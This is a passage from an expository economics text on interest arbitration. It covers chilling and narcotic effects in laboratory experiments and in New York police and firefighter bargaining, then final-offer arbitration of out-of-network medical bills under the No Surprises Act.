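In both main experiments, the conventional arbitrator was a random number generator that ignored the players' offers. A player who conceded 50 units in the talks therefore lost nothing by it if the talks failed, whereas an arbitrator who split the difference would have penalized the concession. The final-offer rule was meant to fix that problem, which conventional arbitration did not have in these experiments. The experiments show that disputes are more common when disagreement costs less, and that final offers did not fix this, but they do not show how the two rules compare when a conventional arbitrator rewards stubbornness.

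How much this matters depends on how real arbitrators behave. The experiments are a reasonable model of conventional arbitration if Farber and Bazerman are right that arbitrators give most of the weight to the facts, but they make conventional arbitration look better than it is if Bloom is right that arbitrators come close to splitting the difference. The chilling argument requires only that the parties believe arbitrators compromise, so a town and a union might hold back concessions even with an arbitrator who would have ignored their offers.

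This could help explain why older experiments favoured final-offer arbitration. These were mock negotiations, and the researchers did not control how the arbitrator decided. Bazerman and Farber cite two by Bazerman and Neale in which people conceded more under the final-offer rule, apparently because it made them consider how their demand would look to someone else. Dickinson distrusts such studies because face-to-face talks introduce influences, like body language, that researchers can't measure. The criticism is fair, but his own design also removes the other side's arguments, which might have persuaded someone that a demand was unreasonable.

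### Why parties disagree at all

Two parties who expect the same award and dislike risk should always settle. The usual explanation for disputes is that each side expects the arbitrator to favour it. In one experiment by Neale and Bazerman, negotiators estimated an average 68 percent chance that the arbitrator would choose their final offer, though only half of all offers can win.

Bazerman and Farber tested whether such optimism is enough to explain the pattern of disputes. When the contract zone is wide, parties can settle even if their expectations differ greatly. If final-offer arbitration produces more settlements, and optimism is the same under both rules, parties with the same expectations of the arbitrator should have a wider zone under final offers. Bazerman and Farber calculated the zones from the behaviour of the arbitrators who had judged the 25 invented pay disputes. The table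 shows their results when both sides expect the arbitrator to favour a 10 percent raise, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The first column expresses risk aversion as the amount each side would give up to avoid a coin toss between gaining and losing one point of pay. All figures are in percentage points.

| Price of avoiding the coin toss | Zone, final-offer | Zone, conventional | Gap between offers, final-offer | Gap between offers, conventional |
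|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| 0.24 | 0.74 | 1.78 | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.43 | 0.72 | 3.18 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

Except when the parties hardly mind risk, the zone is wider under conventional arbitration, because a conventional hearing exposes them to more risk than the final-offer rule, under which they can protect themselves by moderating their offers. In the third row, they place their offers only 2.5 points apart, so the award will be 1.25 points above or below 10 percent. Under conventional arbitration, the award follows the arbitrator's opinion, which typically misses 10 percent by more than that, and neither side can reduce the risk much by moderating its offer. The result held under large changes in the weight that arbitrators give the offers.

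Bazerman and Farber concluded that differing expectations cannot be the whole explanation, since conventional arbitration had the wider contract zone but also more disputes. Their calculation seems sound, but the claim about disputes is weaker than they suggest. Three of the five studies they cite for it are mock negotiations. In the controlled experiments, conventional arbitration had fewer disputes, as its wider zone would predict. If that ranking is correct, differing expectations could explain disputes after all.

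If the ranking in the field really is the reverse, it needs another explanation, and Bazerman and Farber considered four. One is private information. An employer who alone knows its profits may have to endure a dispute to prove that it cannot pay, but this predicts fewer disputes where disputes cost more, which does not fit the ranking. Another is Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which bargainers try to commit themselves to a demand before they know how hard it will be to back down. If only one side commits, it gets a good settlement, and if both do and neither backs down, they have a dispute. Bazerman and Farber could not test this theory, because it makes no clear prediction about the size of the contract zone.

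They found the other two explanations more promising. Under the final-offer rule, parties may see more easily how their offers affect the award, and so consider the other side's view. They may also fear that their concessions will come up at the hearing, which should matter more when they plan to make extreme offers there. In the third row of the table, a union facing conventional arbitration would ask the arbitrator for 16.6 percent but settle for anything above 9.1. To reach a settlement near its limit, it has to reveal that it would take 7.5 points less than it plans to ask for. Under the final-offer rule it would ask for 11.3 and settle for anything above 9.6, a difference of only 1.6 points. Fear of revealing concessions would also account for the laboratory results, since the arbitrators there never heard about concessions.

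### Judging fairness after choosing a side

Optimism about the arbitrator could come from good information that the other side lacks, or from bias towards one's own side. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) tested the second explanation by telling some bargainers their role before they read the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading formed judgements of fairness that leaned towards their own side, and they reached agreement less often. Since everyone read about the same case, the difference must come from reading it as an interested party.

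This *self-serving bias* makes sincere fairness claims harder to reconcile. A union may sincerely believe that inflation should determine pay, and an employer that ability to pay should, after each has noticed which standard helps it. Each will then expect a neutral arbitrator to agree, so it has less reason to withdraw its demand as a hearing approaches than a bargainer who knows its demand is a bluff.

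Dickinson found a similar bias in a separate set of experiments, where players had only a table of numbers to interpret. He asked 30 pairs what figure they expected from the arbitrator. Player A expected 466 on average and player B expected 524, though the true mean was 500. If both were risk-neutral, A would accept nothing above 466 and B nothing below 524, so they would have no contract zone. To close that gap, each would have to give up about 29 units, or 14.5 cents, to avoid an uncertain award with a standard deviation of 30 cents, and few people are that cautious about so little money.

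Dickinson argues that optimism also explains why final-offer arbitration produces more disputes than conventional arbitration, because an optimist expects to do better under it. His proof shows that this is possible when the offers are far enough apart, but the offers predicted for his experiment are slightly closer together than that. The gap formula predicts offers 150 apart, such as 425 from A and 575 from B. B, who expects the arbitrator's figure to average 524, would then think it had about a 66 percent chance of winning and expect an average award of 523, slightly less than under conventional arbitration. B would prefer the final-offer rule only if the offers were more than about 154 apart, or 2.6 standard deviations.

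Optimism itself may push the offers that far. Dickinson's *The Chilling Effect of Optimism* shows that it widens the gap between offers, most of all when it is naive. If each side assumes that the other shares its view of the arbitrator, the gap formula puts A's offer at 391 and B's at 599. Given those offers, B would expect an average award of about 534 and A about 456, a difference of 77 units instead of 58, so the final-offer rule would have made their disagreement worse. Dickinson's experiments confirmed that optimism moves offers further apart, although the average gap of 2.5 standard deviations in the earlier data suggests that the effect on dispute rates is modest.

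Giving bargainers more information helps only a little. Dickinson (2003), in *Expectations and Comparative Arbitration Institutions*, found that it did not fully remove their optimism. A specific recommendation works better. In experiments described in IZA World of Labor, bargainers who received a nonbinding suggested settlement before arbitration had fewer disputes than those under conventional arbitration alone, even when the arbitrator then ignored the suggestion completely. A suggestion makes the award easier to predict, which should reduce the fear of a hearing and so the pressure to settle, but it also gives both sides an obvious number to agree on and corrects unrealistic hopes. The dispute rate was lowest when the arbitrator either mostly adopted the suggestion or mostly ignored it.

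A good adviser might also moderate a negotiator's biases. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, suggest that lawyers may have done this in New Jersey's early police cases, before the parties came to use them mainly to sway the arbitrator. Experience may help too. Dickinson cites evidence from baseball that inexperienced negotiators make more optimistic offers than experienced ones.

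### Dispute rates in the field

The best-known comparison between strikes and arbitration comes from Minnesota, where some public employees could strike and others had to use arbitration. Champlin and Bognanno followed negotiations there from 1973 to 1980. Ricketson reports that 30 percent of negotiations went to arbitration when it was the final step, while only 9 percent of those in which employees could strike reached an impasse. Some of the employees who could strike could also ask for arbitration instead, and excluding them would lower the 9 percent and widen the difference.

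Studies of Canadian public-sector contracts also found more disputes under compulsory arbitration than where employees could strike, according to IZA World of Labor. Laboratory experiments found more disputes with arbitration than without it, and Ashenfelter and colleagues report that their dispute rates broadly agreed with those in comparable field settings. The first step of the chilling argument therefore has good support. The experiments probably exaggerate the effect, though, because bargainers without arbitration lost everything if they disagreed. A strike destroys only part of what the parties are dividing, and many public employees without a new contract keep working under the old one.

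The Minnesota figures have a weakness too, because legislatures impose arbitration on groups whose strikes would be dangerous. Comparing the two systems therefore also means comparing police and firefighters with other public employees. Champlin and Bognanno thought such differences unimportant because all their cases came from similar places. But police might disagree with their employers more often under any procedure, perhaps because danger is hard to price. Selection can also affect the results where unions choose between striking and arbitration before each round of bargaining, as in Canada's federal public service. A union that expects trouble may favour one procedure, which will then appear to cause the trouble.

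Field comparisons between conventional and final-offer arbitration are weaker still. A state usually has one rule for a given group of employees, so comparing the rules means comparing states with different budgets, politics and bargaining histories. New Jersey used both, but conventional arbitration there needed both sides' consent, and parties who could agree on a procedure may also have found it easier to agree on pay. The state's case counts are therefore weak evidence of which rule encourages settlement.

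Procedures with the same name can also differ. Dickinson suggests that some of the success of final offers in the field may come from local modifications, such as chances to revise an offer or a stage of mediation beforehand, rather than the rule itself. Wisconsin's amendment stage, for example, could produce a settlement under any rule. These differences may be why Massachusetts apparently had more impasses after adopting final offers while other studies found fewer. Kong and colleagues estimate that the choice of rule has a smaller effect than Stevens conjectured, which fits both the conflicting field results and the small differences Dickinson found in the laboratory.

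A state could resolve much of this by randomly assigning the two rules to similar towns and counting how many reached agreement under each. IZA World of Labor reports that no such field experiments exist, and recommends in the meantime that mediators propose an explicit settlement that the parties know the arbitrator will see. That advice conflicts with the reasoning behind closed-offer arbitration only if the mediator's proposal reveals what each side had conceded.

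## Police and firefighters in New York: whether arbitration becomes a habit

The experiments and the Minnesota figures concern the chilling effect within a single negotiation, whereas the narcotic effect is a possible effect on later ones. If arbitration is habit-forming, it could gradually replace bargaining, though it was meant as a last resort. Researchers have debated this mainly using records of police and firefighters in New York State, which go back to 1968.

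### The 1974 amendment

New York's Taylor Law of 1967 is named after George Taylor, who chaired the committee that designed it. It gave public employees the right to bargain and kept the state's ban on strikes. When talks deadlocked, the law provided a mediator and then a fact-finder. The committee advised against compulsory arbitration, warning that the parties would be tempted "simply to disagree and let the arbitrator decide". The Empire Center (2013), a fiscally conservative think tank, quotes this warning in criticizing the present system.

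Public employees staged nearly forty strikes in the law's first two years. In 1974 the legislature made binding arbitration the last step for police officers and firefighters as a three-year experiment, and has renewed it repeatedly since. Each side appoints one member of a three-person panel, and the two sides jointly choose a neutral chair. The panel follows the conventional rule and decides each issue by majority vote. An award can cover at most two years unless both sides agree to a longer term.

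After the hearings, the three members meet in private, and the chair usually mediates between the two appointees. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) reports how ten of the state's busiest arbitrators described these sessions. Sometimes the members reach a tacit agreement, but for political reasons the chair still has to write an award and one side has to dissent from it. The number of awards therefore slightly overstates how often bargaining failed.

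### Habit or temperament

A *bargaining unit* is a group of employees who negotiate one contract together. Suppose most units that go to arbitration in one round of bargaining do so again in the next. Arbitration may have made them dependent on it, or they may always have been prone to disputes, perhaps because their city is short of money. The table shows 100 invented units over two rounds under each explanation.

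| Round 1 | Round 2 | Temperament only | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrated | Arbitrated | 34 | 34 |
| Arbitrated | Settled | 16 | 16 |
| Settled | Arbitrated | 16 | 25 |
| Settled | Settled | 34 | 25 |

In the temperament column, half the units are quarrelsome and go to arbitration 80 percent of the time, while the other half go 20 percent of the time. Nothing that happens in round 1 affects round 2. In the habit column, all the units are alike. Each has a 50 percent chance of arbitrating until it has done so once, and a 68 percent chance after that.

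In both columns, 34 of the 50 units that arbitrated in round 1 (68 percent) did so again. Comparing them with the units that settled is even more misleading, because the difference is larger in the column without a habit (68 percent against 32) than in the column with one (68 against 50).

The columns differ in the order of events. If only temperament matters, a unit that arbitrates once in two rounds is equally likely to do so in either round, so 16 units arbitrate only in round 1 and 16 only in round 2. A habit makes it more common for units to settle in round 1 and arbitrate in round 2. A recession that made every unit more likely to arbitrate in round 2 would produce the same pattern.

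### The argument over 1968–76

Kochan and Baderschneider published the first analysis of the New York records in 1978. They counted *impasses*, meaning negotiations that needed at least a mediator. The share of units reaching an impasse rose from 41 percent in the first round of bargaining under the Taylor Law to 47, 59, 61 and 65 percent in the next four. The five largest cities in the sample reached an impasse in 90 percent of their negotiations, and Buffalo did so every time. Fifteen percent of police units and 8 percent of firefighter units never had one.

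In the second and third rounds of bargaining, units that had reached an impasse before were significantly more likely than others to reach one again. By the fourth and fifth rounds, units that used to settle were also reaching impasses, and the difference was no longer significant.

Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalysed these records with methods designed to remove differences in how prone units were to impasse. One method, the *runs test*, examines the order of impasses over three rounds. If a unit's chance of an impasse never changes, two impasses in three rounds are equally likely to fall in any two of them. Butler and Ehrenberg found a narcotic effect in the first three rounds. In the last three, which mostly ran from 1970 to 1974, they found that an impasse made the next one less likely.

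In their reply to Butler and Ehrenberg, Kochan and Baderschneider repeated the test on every unit whose history they had verified. These included several that Butler and Ehrenberg had left out, such as units with a three-year contract or with no new contract in 1975 or 1976. The table shows how many units had each pattern in the last three rounds.

| Impasses in the last three rounds | Butler and Ehrenberg's units | Kochan and Baderschneider's units |
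|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 |
| Third only | 13 | 17 |
| Second only | 13 | 11 |
| First only | 14 | 11 |
| Second and third | 7 | 10 |
| First and third | 11 | 19 |
| First and second | 23 | 11 |
| All three | 16 | 37 |

Among Butler and Ehrenberg's units with two impasses, 23 had them in the first two rounds, 11 in the first and third, and 7 in the last two. If order did not matter, chance would produce numbers at least this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. In the other column the numbers are 10, 19 and 11, and chance would produce numbers at least that uneven about 16 percent of the time. The reversal therefore depends on which units are counted.

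The totals suggest why. In Butler and Ehrenberg's sample, the share of units with an impasse fell from 48 percent in the second of these rounds to 39 percent in the third, while in the larger sample it rose from 51 to 61 percent. A runs test cannot distinguish a general fall in disputes from an effect in which an impasse in one round makes a unit less likely to have another in the next.

Butler and Ehrenberg also tested whether a recent impasse changed the odds of another, using regressions that gave each city its own baseline tendency to reach an impasse. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant. With so few rounds per unit, however, this method is biased towards a negative estimate. A unit with one impasse in four rounds has an average of 25 percent, and its other three rounds are all settlements, so any round that follows the impasse is below average. A second version,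 based on changes between rounds, is a standard way to avoid this problem, and its estimate was also negative.

Kochan and Baderschneider's main objection was that units which always or never had an impasse add nothing to these estimates, although a policy maker concerned about dependence cares mostly about cities like Buffalo. They preferred to define the narcotic effect broadly, as repeated or heavy reliance on a procedure, whereas Butler and Ehrenberg meant only the reliance that comes from having used the procedure before.

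The narrower definition is better for judging whether arbitration is habit-forming, because a city that would have kept having disputes anyway has not acquired a habit. Kochan and Baderschneider accepted this when they attributed Buffalo's record to the city's circumstances. Both pairs of researchers found a narcotic effect in the early rounds but not in later ones. Chelius and Extejt (1985), in *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, refined the test and added records from Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania. Later reviewers cite them for the view that any such effect fades within a few years.

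All this evidence is limited because the New York procedures ended without a binding award until 1974, so the early habit was one of calling in mediators and fact-finders. The term "narcotic effect" obscures this. The records from those years show little about whether parties grow dependent on an arbitrator who decides for them.

### Thirty years of binding awards

Kochan and colleagues returned to New York to compare the first three years of arbitration with 1995–2007. No systematic records survive for the years between, partly because a flood in the state archives destroyed some. Their figures leave out New York City.

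| | Firefighters 1974–76 | Firefighters 1995–2007 | Police 1974–76 | Police 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations reaching an impasse | 57% | 28% | 74% | 40% |
| Negotiations ending in an award | 26% | 7% | 31% | 9% |

The later percentages are based on an estimate of how many contracts came up each year, because nobody counts them. The fall is so large that only a very large error in that estimate could cast doubt on it.

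Mediation also worked better. From 1995 to 2007, mediation or other voluntary means settled 71 percent of firefighter impasses and 78 percent of police impasses without an award. Kochan and colleagues call this a slight increase from 70 percent in the first three years, but the earlier figure appears to be a share of all contracts rather than of impasses. Their rates of impasse and award imply that only 54 to 58 percent of the early impasses ended without an award, so the improvement was considerable.

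A few bargaining units could still depend on arbitration even as its average use falls. Buffalo has needed arbitration for nearly every police and fire contract since 1995, and Syracuse and Rochester were also heavy users. Kochan and colleagues link this to financial distress. The same cities had also relied heavily on fact-finding before arbitration existed, which suggests they were already inclined to seek outside help in contract disputes.

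The Empire Center counted 136 awards to 104 units from 2003 to 2012. At least 72 of those units therefore had only one award in ten years, although a typical unit negotiated three or four times. If all units had been equally likely to arbitrate, the awards would have gone to about 120 different units, so by this rough check, repeat use was only a little more common than chance would produce.

Kochan and colleagues suggest that use of arbitration declined because both sides began by hoping for major victories and learned that panels rarely grant them. The Empire Center likewise says that after decades of awards, each side knows what to expect and settles on terms close to the likely award to avoid the delay and legal fees. Farber's trade-off suggests that predictability could also increase use, since the parties have less to fear from a predictable arbitrator. In New York, agreement about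 the likely award seems to have mattered more than this reduced fear.

Delay became the system's clearest failing. In 1976, panels issued their awards an average of 300 days after the old contract expired. For 2001–06, the average was 790 days for police and 751 for firefighters. Since an award normally covers two years, or 730 days, most of these contracts had expired before panels issued them, and the parties were probably already negotiating the next one.

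Most of the people Kochan and colleagues interviewed blamed the Triborough doctrine, a rule that keeps an expired agreement in force until a new one replaces it. Officers keep what they already have while they wait, and they later receive the raise as a lump sum. A union has reason to wait when budgets are tight, and an employer has reason to wait when budgets are healthy. The doctrine dates from 1972, so it cannot explain the increase by itself, but the parties may have needed several rounds of bargaining to realize how much time it gave them.

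Arbitration's main purpose was to prevent strikes, and no police or firefighter unit has staged a full strike since 1974. The state employment board recorded twelve smaller incidents, such as sickouts and refusals of overtime, eight of them in Yonkers between 1977 and 1981. Over roughly the same period, teachers, who had no right to binding arbitration, struck 33 times. Arbitration may have prevented fewer strikes than this comparison suggests, because police and firefighters had not struck in the last round of bargaining before 1974 either, strikes were illegal throughout, and a union that strikes loses the protection of the Triborough doctrine.

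### Teachers and laboratory pairs

Teachers in British Columbia bargained under compulsory conventional arbitration from 1947 to 1981, long enough for any habit to be detectable. Currie (1989), in *Who Uses Interest Arbitration?*, found that units that had used arbitration in one round were at least 10 percent more likely than others to use it in the next. That pattern alone could again reflect the units' temperament rather than habit. Currie and Farber (1992), in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, used the same field data to test whether past use itself made later use more likely, and found only weak evidence that it did.

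Currie and Farber also ran a laboratory bargaining experiment and found no such effect there. They tested two reasons why arbitration might be habit-forming. A hearing might teach the parties how the arbitrator decides, making another hearing less alarming, or it might change what each side believes about the other. They rejected both explanations and concluded that any habit among the teachers must come from something their simple experiment left out. In real disputes, that could be, for example, the ill feeling that Mas found among police after a loss, or the fact that union leaders can conveniently blame an arbitrator for unpopular terms.

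Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner (2021), in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, found a narcotic effect in the laboratory. They randomly assigned young adults to spend either five to six hours or eight to nine hours in bed each night for a week, and checked their sleep with wrist monitors. Then 233 of them bargained in fixed pairs over $2 a round, with no arbitration for five rounds and final-offer arbitration for five more. Disputes were 15 percentage points more common with arbitration. The more disputes a pair had already had, the less likely it was to settle the current round, and each sleep-deprived member roughly doubled this effect.

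Dickinson and colleagues could assign sleep at random but not a pair's history, so, as in New York, a pair with many past disputes may simply consist of two stubborn people. Stubborn pairs should have kept disagreeing in the rounds without arbitration, but in those rounds pairs with more past disputes were, if anything, less likely to have another. This counts against the stubbornness explanation, though both players lost their money when they disagreed in those rounds, which may have taught even stubborn pairs to settle.

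The size of the basic effect also varied with the sample and the measure of sleep, while the additional effect of tiredness was more consistent. Five rounds in one sitting resemble the first years of the Taylor Law more than the decades that followed, and the positive result matches the early New York pattern. Currie and Farber's null result is closer to the later one. Dickinson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bolton and Katok in which arbitration made bargainers slower to learn each other's preferences. That would produce repeated disputes among beginners, which should eventually become less common as they gain experience.

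### Whether awards raised public costs

Local governments in New York have long complained that arbitration favours unions. The Empire Center found that awards raised base pay by an average of 3.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2007 and 3.3 percent from 2008 to 2012, despite the recession. Only four of the 136 awards froze pay in any year. The center's strongest evidence is that, since 1974, average police and firefighter salaries have grown nearly three times as fast after inflation as those of other public employees outside New York City.

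Kochan and colleagues found that negotiated and arbitrated raises for police were almost identical in 2001–06, at 3.3 to 3.6 percent. The Empire Center rightly answers that this proves little, because towns settle for what they think an arbitrator would award.

A better test compares New York with states that have no arbitration. Kochan and colleagues used census data, adjusted for inflation and for differences in state income, to measure how hourly wages changed between 1990 and 2000.

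| State law | Police | Firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| New York | +6.5% | −0.7% |
| Other states with arbitration | +5.9% | +6.6% |
| Mediation or fact-finding only | +8.8% | +15.7% |
| No bargaining law | +5.3% | +8.7% |

Wages grew fastest in the states that offered bargaining without a binding award. In both 1990 and 2000, police in arbitration states earned about 19 percent more than police in states with no bargaining law, in regressions controlling for age, education and similar factors. Police in mediation and fact-finding states earned about 27 percent more. Collective bargaining may well raise police pay, but some of the gap existed before the laws did. In 1960, wages were already 9.7 percent higher in the states that later adopted them.

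Since these figures start in 1990, they would miss an increase that came soon after 1974. Ashenfelter and Hyslop studied 1970 to 1990 and found that arbitration had almost no effect on police wages on average, with a small positive effect in the Midwest. Neelin, in *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System*, found no effect on teachers' wage rates in British Columbia. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the labour movement, estimates that public employees with binding arbitration earn between 0.35 percent less and 0.76 percent more than those with mediation. Its estimates for employees with the right to strike range from 1.3 to 4.6 percent more.

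The Empire Center compares police and firefighters over the long run with clerks and other employees in the same state. This comparison would show a gap even if police pay had risen faster everywhere for reasons unrelated to arbitration. The interstate estimates address that problem, so they are the better evidence on wages.

The Empire Center asks why police and firefighter unions defend arbitration so tenaciously if it does not raise pay. The unions may value it as insurance. Before 1974, a deadlock could end in a hearing before the legislature of the government that employed them. Unions may also overestimate what arbitration gains them, as bargainers do in laboratory experiments.

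The criticism is more persuasive on benefits, which the wage studies do not measure. Most employers asked for savings on health insurance, but only 54 of the 136 awards included any. In 2009 a panel refused to make police in Orangetown contribute to their premiums, because no other police force in Rockland County did so. Two years later another panel ruled the same way in neighbouring Clarkstown. If panels always follow the terms in neighbouring towns, no town can be the first to win a change through arbitration. Kochan and colleagues also found arbitrators reluctant to introduce new terms, and they saw this as a real limit on the system. The same reluctance also protects employers from novel union demands.

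The Empire Center wanted New York to copy New Jersey's 2 percent cap on awards. In 2011, the cap's first year, new filings for police and fire arbitration in New Jersey fell by 81 percent. A state task force attributed the drop to the cap and to uncertainty about the new procedures. Parties that gave up arbitration so quickly when the terms changed had probably been using it because they benefited from it, rather than out of habit.

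## Medical bills in the United States: final offers at high volume

Arbitrators who apply the final-offer rule to American medical bills now issue more than 6,000 awards a day. By comparison, arbitration panels in New York issued 136 police and firefighter awards in ten years.

American insurers negotiate prices with the doctors and hospitals in their networks. A patient in an emergency may be treated by someone outside the network, who could once bill the patient for whatever the insurer did not pay. Congress passed the No Surprises Act in 2020, and since 2022 it has banned such bills for emergency care, air ambulances and out-of-network care at in-network hospitals. The insurer and the provider must now settle the price between themselves.

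The insurer first pays the provider. If the provider thinks the payment is too low, the two must negotiate, and if that fails, either can start arbitration. The provider has the first choice of arbitrator from a list of certified firms. Each side then submits a final offer. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, which in 2026 was between $425 and $800 for a single dispute, and both sides pay the government a smaller administrative fee. A side that does not submit an offer or pay its fees loses automatically.

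Arbitrators must consider the *qualifying payment amount*, called the benchmark here. It is the median rate in the insurer's contracts for the same service, specialty and region. The law also lists other factors, including rates the two sides agreed on in the past, and bars arbitrators from considering what Medicare pays.

Fierce Healthcare's *No Surprises Act dispute resolutions have driven $5B in costs, study finds* reports that some states adopted the final-offer rule for medical bills before Congress did. Lawmakers expected the rule to work as Stevens had argued. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, repeated his argument in a footnote, quoting a law journal article on baseball that says the rule "leads to a convergence of offers". The Congressional Budget Office expected awards to be close to in-network rates, which would lower insurance premiums by up to 1 percent.

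### Two and a half million disputes

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency that helps run the system, publishes the official counts. Its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* shows that providers and insurers filed 1,186,812 disputes in the first half of 2025 and 1,372,563 in the second. The government had forecast about 22,000 a year. Hoadley and Watts report in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* (2026) that filings reached 1.75 million in the first half of 2026.

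Despite these numbers, most claims appear not to reach arbitration. An insurers' trade group surveyed its members and found that providers accepted the first payment on about 76 percent of the claims the law covered in 2024, while 18 percent were settled by negotiation and 6 percent went to arbitration. The arbitration share is close to the 7 percent of unsigned baseball players who got a ruling in 2026. Public data cannot confirm the survey, and accepting a first payment is not the same as reaching a compromise. Hoadley and Watts found that many small local practices do not use arbitration, even though they may also think their payments are too low.

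Providers won about 85 percent of decisions in the second half of 2025, and the winning figure was above the benchmark in 87 percent of them. The median award in 2025 was 445 percent of the benchmark when providers won and 105 percent when insurers won. The top tenth of awards were at least 1,771 percent of the benchmark. The table shows the median award when providers won, as a percentage of the benchmark.

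| Service | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 235% | 280% | 315% |
| Radiology | 409% | 559% | 468% |
| Anesthesia | 199% | 247% | 315% |
| Surgery | 712% | 1,009% | 1,355% |
| Neurology | 974% | 1,464% | 2,450% |

A few companies file most of the disputes. The ten largest filers filed 66 percent of them in the second half of 2025. HaloMD, which files on behalf of providers, and the physician groups Team Health and SCP Health together filed 38 percent. One dispute can cover several bills, and concentration is higher when each bill is counted separately. Radiology Partners, HaloMD and Team Health filed more than three quarters of the bills that arbitrators resolved in 2025.

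### Why insurers keep offering the benchmark

In theory, final offers centre on the award that the parties expect the arbitrator to think appropriate, which need not be the benchmark, and each side should win about half the time. The figures for 2025 are far from this. Suppose an insurer offers 100 percent of the benchmark, the provider asks for 445 percent, and the provider wins 85 percent of such cases. If the insurer raised its offer to 200 percent, it would pay 100 points more in the 15 percent of cases it already wins, or 15 points on average across all cases. It would save 245 points in each additional case it won, so it would save money overall if its win rate rose by more than about 6 percentage points. This calculation is crude because it treats typical figures as though they came from one dispute, but it suggests that many insurers are offering too little to do well in arbitration.

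Some insurers make no real offer. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Health Insurers Say Arbitration Is Broken* (2026) reports an analysis of the 2025 data by three societies representing anesthesiologists, emergency physicians and radiologists. Insurers submitted nothing for 24.5 percent of the disputed bills and offered $1 or less for another 8.2 percent. For a further 30.4 percent, they offered more than $1 but no more than the benchmark. If arbitrators choose the offer closer to their own valuation, an offer of $1 wins only when the arbitrator values the service at less than about half of what the provider asks.

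The societies' members profit from high awards, and the newsletter's author is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. But the official figures also show many defaults, in 17 percent of decisions in the second half of 2025. Defaults do not explain the providers' high win rate, since providers won 84 percent of the cases in which both sides took part, compared with 90 percent of the defaults. Low offers from insurers are a better explanation.

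An insurer may not mind losing in arbitration if someone else pays the award. Many employers cover their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, so the employer pays the award and often the arbitration fees. Some contracts also give the administrator a share, commonly 25 to 40 percent, of the difference between what an out-of-network provider billed and what the plan paid. If a doctor bills $3,000 and the plan pays $1,000, a 30 percent share is $600. Such a contract rewards the administrator for low payments, but how much it affects the offers in arbitration is unknown.

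Teachers Health Trust, an employer's health plan, covers 35,000 people in Clark County, Nevada. By the summer of 2024, its insurer's charges for handling arbitration cases equaled 7 percent of what the plan paid for emergency care, according to Marketplace's *How a law to protect patients from surprise billing shifted the cost* (2026). A vice president of the plan called Team Health, and they agreed on a contract within a few weeks, which saved $500,000 in fees in a year. Other employers have refused similar contracts because the prices were far above market rates.

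Some insurers also do not pay when they lose. The New York Times analysed more than 400,000 of HaloMD's cases and found that 29 percent of awards from January 2024 to July 2026 were unpaid, although the law requires payment within 30 days. HaloMD is fighting lawsuits from five insurers, and Cigna disputes its figures. Most large insurers told the newspaper that they withhold payment when they consider a claim ineligible, even if the arbitrator has accepted it.

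Providers have little recourse when insurers don't pay awards. On 17 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that a plastic surgery practice could not sue Cigna over more than $3 million in unpaid awards. Mondaq's *No Surprises Here* (2026) explains that the court left enforcement to regulators, as the Fifth Circuit had in an earlier case. Regulators had issued no penalties for nonpayment by November, according to the New York Times. Stevens's rule works by making a loss costly, so an insurer that can ignore the award has less reason to make an offer that might win.

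### The fight over the benchmark

The government's 2022 rules told arbitrators to consider the benchmark first. The Texas Medical Association, a doctors' group, sued that September, arguing that this favoured insurers. A district court struck down the instruction in February 2023, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in August 2024. Lindsey Murtagh, who wrote the original arbitration rules, told Marketplace that any fix to the law has to make a benchmark price central again.

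Her argument is plausible but hard to test with the available records. The system opened in April 2022, and detailed data on awards start in 2023, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Providers won about 80 percent of cases in 2023 and 85 percent in 2024, but most of that increase came from insurers defaulting more often. The steady rise in emergency and surgical awards fits her argument better than the rise in the win rate does.

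Providers say the benchmark itself is wrong. In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), decided on 11 August, the full Fifth Circuit agreed with them on two of three points. Insurers often send doctors a standard price list, and the doctors negotiate only the prices of services they actually provide. The other prices stay on the list as "ghost rates", some as low as $1. The court ruled that insurers may not count ghost rates in the median used as the benchmark, and must include bonus and incentive payments. It let insurers leave out one-off agreements, such as those for a single air ambulance flight.

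The judges inferred that the benchmarks were artificially low because there were so many disputes and providers won so often. That inference is weaker than their reading of the statute, because low offers from insurers and generous arbitrators would produce the same pattern. Hoadley and Watts estimate that the system cost $16.6 billion in 2025, mostly from awards above the benchmark. Even doubling the benchmark would lower this by only about $2.3 billion. Their work received funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, and the estimate leaves out any effect of the law on in-network prices.

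The two sides also argue from different standards. Insurers mostly base their offers on the benchmark. CMS reports that providers often base theirs on what the same insurer paid them in the past, in or out of network. Other providers go by what doctors charge. CBS News' *No Surprises Act shielded patients from big medical bills* describes a plastic surgeon who won more than $400,000 for a breast reduction. The insurer said it had previously paid him $6,000 to $30,000 for the procedure. His spokesman replied that insurers manipulate their benchmarks and that the surgeon relies on market data from FAIR Health, an independent nonprofit.

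If arbitrators might follow either standard, their views will cluster around two figures, with few in between. Under Brams and Merrill's theorem, there may then be no stable pair of offers, in which case the two sides would have little reason to converge.

### Past awards and the choice of arbitrator

Arbitrators could also be copying earlier awards, as New Jersey's police arbitrators reportedly did, though there is no direct evidence of this in medical billing. But providers cite past out-of-network payments, so each award that an insurer pays can support a higher demand in the next case. Awards would then tend to climb, as they have in surgery and neurology, although radiology awards fell in 2025.

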